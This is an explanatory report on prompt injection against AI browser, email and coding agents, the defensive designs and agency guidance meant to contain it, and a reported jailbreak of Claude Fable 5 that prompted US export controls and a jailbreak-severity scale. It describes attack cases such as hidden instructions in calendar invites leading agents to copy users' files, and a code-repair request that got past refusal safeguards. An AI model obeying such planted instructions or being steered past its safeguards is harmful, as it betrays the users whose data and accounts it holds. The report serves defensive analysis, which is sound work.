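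When Anthropic later moved the extension from beta to general release, it also made automatic approval of safe actions the default. The new classifier blocks actions that don't match the user's request, which should help against prompt injection. It may help much less when another program has forged the request, because the agent's actions would then match it. Anthropic's release post does not mention Manifold's findings, so customers cannot tell from it whether the default changed before or after a fix.

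### How often attackers succeed in real use

There is little public evidence about how often prompt injections harm users of browser agents. Fortune (2025) reported that people were posting successful attacks on Atlas within days of its launch, but these were demonstrations, and Zenity tested Comet in its own laboratory. OpenAI described its December work as finding attacks before they appeared in the wild. Anthropic lists "real-world monitoring" among the sources of its training examples, which implies that it has seen some attacks in the wild. Neither company gave a count of such attacks in those posts.

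A low number of known victims would not be very reassuring. In Zenity's tests, the agent gave the user the expected answer while copying her files, and many of its actions would have looked legitimate in a company's logs. A victim might discover the theft weeks later and never connect it with the calendar invitation that triggered it.

The companies are better placed to count attacks. Willison pointed out that OpenAI can watch its entire user base for new attack patterns. OpenAI could publish the number of attacks it has confirmed, with a warning that it has surely missed others. That figure would also make the success rates more useful, because the number of hijacked agents depends on how often users encounter attacks as well as how often attacks succeed. The Chrome Web Store listed more than 3 million users for Claude's extension, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw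 enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. If one user in a thousand encountered a capable attack each month, a success rate of 0.3% would mean about nine hijacked agents a month, and a rate of 11.2% would mean about 336. If one user in ten did, both numbers would be a hundred times larger. The public has almost no information about how often users encounter such attacks.

### Whether the comparison with phishing is fair

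One argument for releasing these products is that they are useful. AI tools can reach many internal dashboards and older systems only through a browser, and Anthropic's staff were already using early versions to manage calendars and expense reports. A company can also argue that internal tests miss attacks that appear in ordinary browsing, so a pilot with willing customers makes the later product safer. Anthropic's results after the pilot are some evidence for this, though it did not separate the pilot's contribution from those of its red-teamers and automated attackers. Anthropic also remarked that competing browser agents were already appearing. This was a good reason to hurry the research, but it is a less persuasive argument for release because competitors' products did not make Anthropic's any safer.

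Both Anthropic and OpenAI compared prompt injection to phishing and other scams. People still use email although nobody has eliminated phishing, and no one considers it negligent to offer an email service. On this view, a browser agent needs good defences but not perfect ones, because requiring perfection would rule out much ordinary software.

The comparison explains why perfection is the wrong standard, but it is less useful for deciding who should bear the risk. A person who falls for a phishing email has at least seen the email and made a mistake. The user in OpenAI's demonstration made no mistake and had only asked for an out-of-office reply. Willison adds that he would lend a trusted friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, and an AI system faces none.

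Warnings also vary in how much they help. Running the agent logged out protects the user's accounts and takes one decision, but it rules out many of the tasks people want the agent for. Checking a confirmation before a payment is also manageable. Watching the agent the whole time mostly defeats the purpose of having one. Nobody can reasonably expect users to judge which websites might contain hidden instructions, because these may be invisible and may sit in a comment on an otherwise trustworthy page. Willison calls it unfair to burden almost any user with such security decisions.

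Stuckey compared the situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s, when people had to learn responsible habits. Willison doubts that the average user ever learned them. He thinks viruses have been contained much better on mobile platforms, which tightly restrict what software can do. If he is right, the history of viruses suggests that vendors should put built-in restrictions ahead of advice to users.

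### What separates a defensible release from a negligent one

A company can defensibly release an agent that it knows attackers will sometimes hijack. If such releases were ruled out, there would be no browser agents, and customers who use them carefully would lose something valuable. But the company should first measure the weakness under realistic conditions, with attackers who adapt, many attempts, and the settings customers will use. Otherwise it can't know whether its product fails one time in ten or one in a thousand. Anthropic met this condition only in part in August 2025, when it published results from 123 test cases run in a mode it did not recommend. Its November test came closer, with an adaptive attacker and 100 attempts per environment.

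A developer also has to disclose what it found. OpenAI told users plainly what kind of harm to expect from Atlas but gave no rate, so they could not judge how likely it was. A useful disclosure gives the rate, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place, and the company should update it when a harder test produces a worse result. Anthropic made such an update when it published the 16.7% rate for Opus 4.5, though by then it had newer models to recommend.

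An agent's powers should be limited according to its measured risk. At 11.2%, a confirmation step for purchases and a ban on financial sites were necessary, and a general release in autonomous mode would have been reckless. Perplexity's decision to let Comet read local files looks negligent in the everyday sense. Brave had already warned the company that attackers could steer the agent, and an ordinary code change could have removed the access. Courts may apply a different test for negligence, which California's lawsuit against OpenAI over another incident could influence. Developers also have many other ways to limit the damage from a hijacked agent.

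Finally, a company should be ready to withdraw all or part of the product if the risk is worse than it thought. Anthropic wrote at launch that it wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but it did not say what rate would justify expanding or make it pull back. A threshold set in advance is harder to reinterpret once millions of people are using the product.

OpenAI showed that it can close a browser at short notice when it gave Atlas users about 30 days to save their data before the browser was due to stop working on 9 August 2026. It made the decision for commercial reasons, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) explains, and moved the agent into a new desktop app.

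Developers can also withdraw only part of an agent, which is much easier to demand. Anthropic could have disabled "Act without asking" for every customer when it confirmed Manifold's report in May. Customers would have had to click an approval box for a few weeks, but no other extension could have used the flaw to read their email without their noticing.

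## What developers can contain when they cannot stop prompt injection

Perplexity eventually protected Comet users' files by blocking the browser's access to them, without making the model any harder to fool. Most published advice on securing agents now takes the same approach, which is to accept that an attacker will sometimes control the model and limit what he can do next. The advice is voluntary, but it is a good source of proposed requirements for developers' security teams.

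### Why a complete fix is unlikely

Prompt injection looks a lot like SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass a visitor's text to the database in a form it can never run as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance is dangerous. The article explains that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can label a stranger's text as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but nothing inside the model enforces the boundary between data and instructions.

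David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but he doubts that they can fix a language model in the same way. He therefore wants developers to make attacks rarer and less damaging, and to accept that some risk will remain. He says a system that can't tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model.

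His argument is about how current models work, and he says only that a complete fix may never come. Training and filters have since made injection much rarer in some products. For example, no attack succeeded in Anthropic's tests of 129 browser scenarios. But developers still have to plan for attacks that get through, because no finite set of tests can establish that a model will resist every input the way a parameterised query protects a database whatever the visitor types.

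David C advises developers who cannot stop prompt injection to assume that the attacker has direct access to all the agent's tools. He also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails a company can't open its files, so an agent that has just read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule is easy to remember but very strict. An email assistant that followed it exactly would lose access to the user's own mail as soon as it opened a message from a stranger.

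### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, or change something or communicate with the outside. The limit applies until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections. If a task requires all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. A new session starts with an empty context window (the text the model can read), so an injection from the previous session is gone.

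Data theft normally requires all three, because an attacker has to get instructions into the agent, reach data worth stealing and send it out. A developer can block any of these steps, and each choice restricts the agent differently. In Meta's hypothetical examples, a travel assistant reads the web and has the user's private details, so it must ask her before it books anything. A research assistant can visit any website and fill in forms, so it runs in a browser without the user's logins, much like the logged-out mode of Atlas. A coding agent can change a company's production systems, so it reads only material from authors the company trusts.

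Comet broke this rule because it read strangers' invitations, had access to local files and could contact outside servers. The three GitHub agents that Guan attacked also broke it. The rule's main advantage is that these agents' developers could have used it to notice the problem before release, without knowing of any particular attack.

The test is crude, though. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change important things may do a lot of damage without seeing any private data. An agent that reads messages only from trusted senders is still exposed if an attacker takes over one of those senders' accounts, or if one of them forwards a stranger's message. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to older security principles and acknowledges that it doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's answer.

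### Designs that separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They therefore propose six designs that limit what an agent can do. Each is meant to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once the agent has read it.

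The strictest design is the action selector, in which the model picks from a list of preset actions and never receives the results, so hostile text in them can't influence it. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct her to the payment settings. But the developer has to foresee every request a customer might make.

In plan-then-execute, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, a malicious calendar entry can't add a second email to the plan, but it can change what the boss receives. Code-then-execute is similar, but the agent writes its plan as a small computer program.

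Willison proposed another design, the dual LLM, in 2023. One model has the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the second model's output in a variable, which the first model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. A simpler version, map-reduce, gives each document to a separate model that may return only a very limited answer, such as yes or no. An agent collecting invoices this way might include one wrong file, but that file couldn't make it send all the others.

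The sixth design, context minimisation, deletes the user's request after the agent has acted on it. This helps when the user is hostile or has unknowingly pasted in hostile text.

How much usefulness a design loses depends on the task. A database agent that never reads its query results can still answer many questions, but it can't notice that an answer is inadequate and try a better query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reason through ten such applications but run no test attacks. Their analysis shows which attack routes each design should close, but companies could still make mistakes when building it.

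### The main safeguards and their costs

On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). It contains more than a hundred recommendations for developers, vendors and the organisations that operate agents. It doesn't rank them, so a small company could follow fifty and miss the most important one. The most useful recommendations for containing prompt injection concern a few familiar safeguards.

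Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts, so an attacker who compromises one minor tool it uses can alter contracts and approve payments. With narrower access, the same attack would achieve much less. However, someone has to work out in advance what the agent will need, and a user whose agent lacks a permission has to stop and grant it. The agencies also recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges. This restriction would have prevented the attack on Windsurf, whose agent could add programs to the editor's settings file.

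Isolation, usually in a sandbox, keeps a hijacked agent away from the rest of the computer, often with little loss of usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge, for example, that a sandbox for their database agent's code would not make the agent less useful. But an attacker could still get data out through the analysis the agent produces, because the sandbox doesn't protect information that the agent needs for its work.

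Network limits stop an agent from contacting servers its developer hasn't approved, so attackers have fewer ways to get stolen data out. These limits also rule out open-ended web research, and the list of approved servers has to be narrower than Claude Code's, which included all of Hugging Face.

Developers can also keep secrets such as passwords and access keys away from any model that reads strangers' text. A separate program can hold the key and make requests on the agent's behalf, so a hijacked agent can misuse the key during the session but can't reveal it. The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, so that a stolen key soon stops working. These measures take more engineering but barely affect users, so it is hard to see why the GitHub agents needed readable keys in the same place as strangers' comments.

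Requiring a person's approval can stop a harmful action that all the other measures would allow. The agencies want approval required for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting important records, and they want the designer or operator, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Each approval request takes some of the user's time and attention.

Logging can help a company discover an attack and work out whom to warn, though it doesn't prevent attacks by itself. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine his attack, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of one. Full logs are large, and in an email product they would contain the user's private messages. They can also be misleading, because a hijacked agent's actions appear under a trusted identity.

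The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Few buyers of a browser agent or an email assistant could follow that advice and still use the product for the tasks they bought it for.

### What US standards do not yet cover

NIST has a long-established catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and plans supplements called overlays that would adapt it to AI. The companies that would use them mostly like this approach. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the commonest request in filings to NIST, including those from Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend the existing frameworks and not build a new one. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, likewise found wide agreement that basic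 security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. But NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, still describes the overlays for agents as proposed. (An executive order of September 2026 requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in model tests. *Key Practices* defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither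 its operator nor an adversary directed, so an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions seems to fall outside the definition. The document's containment measures would still help against hijacking, but it addresses a different problem and does not supply the missing standard.

### An email assistant that reads strangers' messages

Suppose an assistant can read a user's whole inbox and can send, move and delete mail without asking her. It does all three things on Meta's list, and an attacker can reach it by sending her an email. He might try to steal private messages, write to her colleagues in her name, hide an important warning from her, or make the assistant give her a false summary. The limits below draw mostly on proposals from Meta and from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

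| Limit on the assistant | What a stranger's message can no longer do | What it can still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads mail only from trusted senders | Reach the model directly | Arrive through a friend's hijacked account or a forwarded message | Help with mail from new contacts |
| It can't read older mail | Expose past correspondence | Send unwanted mail in her name | Replies that draw on earlier messages |
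| It sends only to approved addresses | Send her mail to an address the attacker picked | Mislead colleagues on the list, or delete mail | Automatic replies to anyone new |
| It asks before every consequential action | Cause such an action without her approval | Succeed if she is careless or can't see the change | Time, especially if she uses it by voice |
| It fixes its plan before reading anything | Add actions, such as a deletion | Change the text or recipients of planned mail | Tasks whose steps depend on what a message says |
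| A separate model without tools reads the mail | Give orders to the model that has the tools | Distort summaries and drafts | Little in most tasks, though it is harder to build |

Restricting the recipients prevents the most obvious kind of theft, but mail inside a company can still do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker could have the assistant ask a coworker to approve something dangerous or ignore an alert. Deletion is easier to deal with, because the developer can have the assistant move unwanted messages to a folder from which the user can recover them for a month.

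A fixed plan would probably have prevented the attack OpenAI demonstrated on Atlas, because a plan to set up an out-of-office reply does not include sending a resignation letter to the chief executive. The agent could still have written a strange out-of-office message, which would be embarrassing but easier to correct than a resignation.

The hardest request for such an assistant is to answer a stranger's email with whatever information he asks for. The user has approved him as a recipient, and the plan includes both searching her mail and replying to him. But hidden text in his email could make the assistant search for more than he openly requested and include it in a form she can't see, so even a careful user might approve the reply.

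A developer can limit the damage from prompt injection by having the user choose which messages the assistant may read. An attacker could then obtain at most those messages, even if the injection succeeds. This is less convenient for the user, who also wants help finding the right messages. Choosing messages is probably too much trouble for routine questions, so the developer could instead let the assistant search a small folder of material that the user would be happy for anyone to see.

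### How far the limits hold

Measures to stop the model from being fooled have improved but remain uneven. In published studies, attackers who adapted to the defences usually succeeded. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 failed more than half the time after 200 attempts, though its later models did much better. David C advises against relying on filters that block known malicious phrases, and he distrusts any product whose seller promises to "stop" prompt injection.

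A limit in ordinary code doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but developers still have to build it correctly. Guan got past three such protections in GitHub's Copilot agent, Zenity got around Perplexity's first fix, and OX Security defeated the list of permitted commands in Flowise. These failures are reason to doubt any design document that calls an attack impossible. They are still easier to deal with than a model's susceptibility to prompt injection, because engineers can find and close the gap, and the vendor can tell customers which version contains the repair. Containment turns part of a model-level flaw into product-level flaws that the usual disclosure process can handle.

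User approval is harder to assess because its success depends on the user. If an attacker sends 100 emails, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% without approval. That falls to about 10% if the user catches nine out of ten harmful requests, but only to about 39% if the user has grown tired of approval prompts and catches half.

Several groups of engineers expect this fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn of "tired or overloaded human verifiers approving unsafe actions", Meta lists users who blindly confirm a warning among the ways its rule can fail, and Delimarsky raised the same worry about MCP servers. These are expert judgements, and none includes a measured rate. Anthropic made automatic approval of safe actions the default in its Chrome extension, which suggests that constant prompts were a nuisance but doesn't show how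 often people approved something harmful.

It is still plausible that users will stop reading approval requests. Someone who sees 40 each working day will answer about 10,000 in a year, and perhaps none of them will be malicious, so she has little reason to keep reading. Developers should therefore ask rarely, only about actions that matter, such as a payment or a message to a new recipient, and show exactly what will happen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that many users could not judge a computer command even if they read it carefully, so asking them to approve one protects the vendor from blame more than it protects the user.

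### Which harms a developer can prevent

If a harm requires a power the agent doesn't need, developers can reliably prevent it by withholding that power. An email assistant can't reveal a password it never receives or permanently erase a message if it has no tool for doing so. A browser agent can't read local files if ordinary code blocks it, and a coding agent can't install new tools if it can't write to its own settings. A developer that leaves such a power in place should have to explain what it is for. These limits may occasionally fail because of a bug, which the developer should fix like any other.

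Developers can reduce harms that arise from the task itself, but not eliminate them. An assistant that summarises strangers' mail may repeat a lie that one of them planted, and one that drafts replies may include something it should have left out. Better training, separate reading models and careful approval reduce such mistakes. Treating every mistake as negligence would be unreasonable, but developers should measure how often they occur and tell customers.

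A third group depends on how the customer sets up the agent. A company that connects an agent to its payroll system, turns off approvals and leaves the network open has taken on risks that the developer may not know about. OpenAI advises business customers to consider where an agent runs and what it can access. It also accepts that access controls must keep working when the agent is mistaken or misaligned. Customers can follow this advice only if the developer provides usable controls and tells them how often the agent fails.

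The developer also chooses the settings that most customers will never change. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* gives the example of OpenClaw, the agent that the tampered version of Cline installed. OpenClaw can run its tools in an isolated container, which its documentation describes as an imperfect boundary, but users have to turn this option on. A safeguard with little downside for users should be on by default, and anyone who needs more freedom can turn it off. A customer who knowingly does so should bear more of the responsibility for what follows. How much more is unsettled. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

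## Claude Fable 5: a reported jailbreak that took a model off the market

Limiting what an agent can access helps much less against jailbreaks than against prompt injection, because a user who jailbreaks a model may only want text from it. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. Anthropic switched the model off for all customers and restored it on 1 July. The company considered the jailbreak minor, while officials considered it a threat to national security, and they had no agreed way to measure its severity.

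### How the report reached the government

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for defensive work. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

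Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to get Fable 5 to give information about software vulnerabilities that it should have withheld. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to the Irish Times and *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which also traces how the finding reached the government. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He told Bessent that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too.

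Other details are less certain. The Irish Times says Jassy spoke with officials on the Friday. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, could not determine when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, though it was probably only days before the order. According to Fortune (2026), it is unclear whether the White House asked Amazon to run the tests.

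There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, but was given no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

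The order barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model without government approval. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and the order also covered its own foreign employees, so the company shut off access for everyone.

Telling a government about a jailbreak is easier to defend than telling it about an ordinary bug, because warning users about a jailbreak does little to protect the likely victims. But Amazon's finding passed from a chief executive to a Treasury secretary, and an export order followed, all in about a day. None of these accounts mentions a technical check by CAISI, the government's own testers, before the order.

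### The dispute over severity

The public debate took place largely without access to Amazon's report. The fullest description of it comes from Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes.

Moussouris explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris regards all this as normal defensive work, not a way around a safeguard.

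On 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the results as "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This matters because exploit development is on Anthropic's list of activities that Fable 5 should block. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a script that tests a patch often has to trigger the original flaw.

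Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could produce the same results. In its tests, many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but about 100 security professionals signed an open letter making much the same comparison, according to Kahn. Most of them had not seen Amazon's report.

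Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Many models can find flaws that are already public or that someone has planted for a test. An official could accept this and still worry that the technique would get Fable 5 to find much harder flaws, which weaker models miss. To settle this, someone would have had to try the technique on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

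The government has explained its view mostly through unnamed officials. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On that view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same bugs hardly mattered, because officials were concerned about what else the model behind Fable 5 could do. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The Hacker News reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote publicly that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak.

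Anthropic had told officials that the technique was simple and revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Anthropic may have been right, but a vendor that holds this view has little reason to rush a fix, so the officials' complaint is plausible. Staff at Cursor and GitHub had also dismissed reports that they later acted on.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The Hacker News cites a Semafor report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had by then given more organisations access to Mythos, which had damaged officials' trust in the company. If these reports are right, even a perfect technical answer to Amazon's finding might not have satisfied officials.

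CAISI tested Fable 5's launch safeguards and their replacements. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only public source for that judgment, which concerns the safeguards as a whole, not the danger of Amazon's technique.

Some independent evidence from the following month favours Anthropic. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reports that it attacked four leading models under identical conditions, trying to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It did not break the safeguards of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it broke those of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. FAR.AI published this on 29 July, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5's safeguards, so the results are weaker evidence about the version Amazon tested.

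### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic classes jailbreaks as minor, narrow or universal. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the safeguards would normally block but that is very unlikely to cause harm. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor and knew of no universal one.

Universal jailbreaks are worse than narrow ones because a cyberattack usually takes several steps. An attacker may have to find a flaw, write code to exploit it, avoid detection and copy out data. A universal jailbreak can help with all of these steps and be reused on the next victim, while a narrow one helps with a single step and the attacker needs another technique, or their own skill, for the rest. Still, a narrow jailbreak could do great harm if it revealed an unknown flaw in widely used software.

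Anthropic's strategy was to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them take a lot of work to find, and to watch for the ones that got through. It kept customers' data for 30 days so that its staff could investigate jailbreaks. At launch, it had said it probably could not prevent jailbreaks altogether. About a year earlier, it had invited the public to attack an older set of defences. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that participants broke those defences after five days and roughly 3,700 hours of work, and found a universal jailbreak.

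There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that any developer can do better. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. A company can still measure how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works and what the attacker would gain.

### What "fixed" meant

US officials gave different accounts of what they wanted. One told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the stand-off. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Anthropic delivered something closer to a patch for the jailbreak.

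Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model and the model's answers, and blocks any that look dangerous. The classifier targets the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic says it blocks it in over 99% of cases. The company says the answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June.

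The 99% figure comes from Anthropic, which did not publish the number of trials behind it. Resilient Cyber's article says CAISI verified the figure, but Anthropic's post says only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought highly of them. The figure also covers only the one known technique.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so a user who repeated Amazon's experiment might still get many of the same answers. The fix is more useful against someone who tries the technique on harder code, because it keeps them from using the stronger model.

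Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging, so the burden falls on ordinary programmers. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Before adding this classifier, it had already made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the filters were "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

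It gave no rate for these false alarms, and even a low rate could matter. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of attacks but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. These figures are invented, but attacks are surely rare among coding requests, so most of the people a classifier blocks are likely to be innocent.

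Moussouris had argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence. She was wrong on the first point if "fix" means blocking the reported technique, but she seems to have been right on the second. Anthropic lists repairing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign work that its classifiers are not meant to block, yet Amazon's researchers got their results by asking the model to repair code. A classifier has to predict from the text whether the user wants to patch a flaw or exploit it, and the two requests can look identical.

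### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), rates findings on four axes and runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below.

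| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack one technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
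| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

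The scorer adds the four scores, and the total determines the provisional level. Addition makes sense if each point stands for a multiple of the risk, as on a logarithmic scale. If a point meant three times the risk, two extra points on one axis and one on another would mean 27 times the risk. But if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is.

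Nobody may lower the provisional level, but Anthropic can raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger. Anthropic gives three examples: a technique has exposed a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, no remedy is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another. The ban on lowering the level makes sense because a company that rates its own products will often be tempted to find reasons why a bad score overstates the problem, and because a rating that is too low can do more harm than one that is too high.

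The rule gives less protection than it seems to because it applies only after someone has scored the axes, and the capability gain score depends on a judgment about what other tools can do. A company that wants a low rating can decide at the start that the gain was zero, rather than lower the total afterward.

The draft's rules for scoring discoverability can conflict. A technique can score zero if a trusted reporter has kept it secret, but it should get the full score if it is very easy to find. Amazon's technique arguably met both conditions when it reached Anthropic. The second rule seems the better guide because others were likely to rediscover the technique.

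### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find the flaw, first at that time and then today.

In the 2021 version, no other tool or model can find the flaw. The attacker gains something even experts lack, so capability gain is high and the other three axes count towards the total. If the technique worked only on this one flaw, it would score zero for breadth. Anthropic could still raise the final level, because its first example of a reason to do so is a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

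Today every scanner detects Log4Shell. An attacker who gets a model to find it learns nothing he couldn't learn from a free tool, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the result is CJS-0. The model's output is the same in both versions of the example, but the attacker now has other ways to find the flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's examples, in which a public prompt that disabled a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would rate CJS-4.

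This moving baseline is the best idea in the draft. A company that treated every forbidden answer as an emergency would waste its engineers' time on information anyone can look up, and might miss a jailbreak that really helps an attacker. A government deciding whether to take a product away from its users could also reasonably start with this baseline and ask what an attacker could do with the model that he couldn't do without it.

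### Who decides, and compared with what

By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would presumably rate CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything in the report. Officials would probably have rejected that score, because they worried that the technique might unlock more than the report described. The scale would have made the disagreement clearer, but resolving it would also have required a scorer both sides trusted.

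Resilient Cyber's article similarly objects that a scale AI companies own and maintain will face the same doubts as a software vendor's ratings of its own bugs. It would prefer a neutral organisation to maintain the scale, and favours AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities from the security non-profit OWASP. The article's author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS, where Anthropic is also represented. Even with a neutral scale, an outsider could check a claim of zero gain only if the company let her test the model and named the tools it used for comparison.

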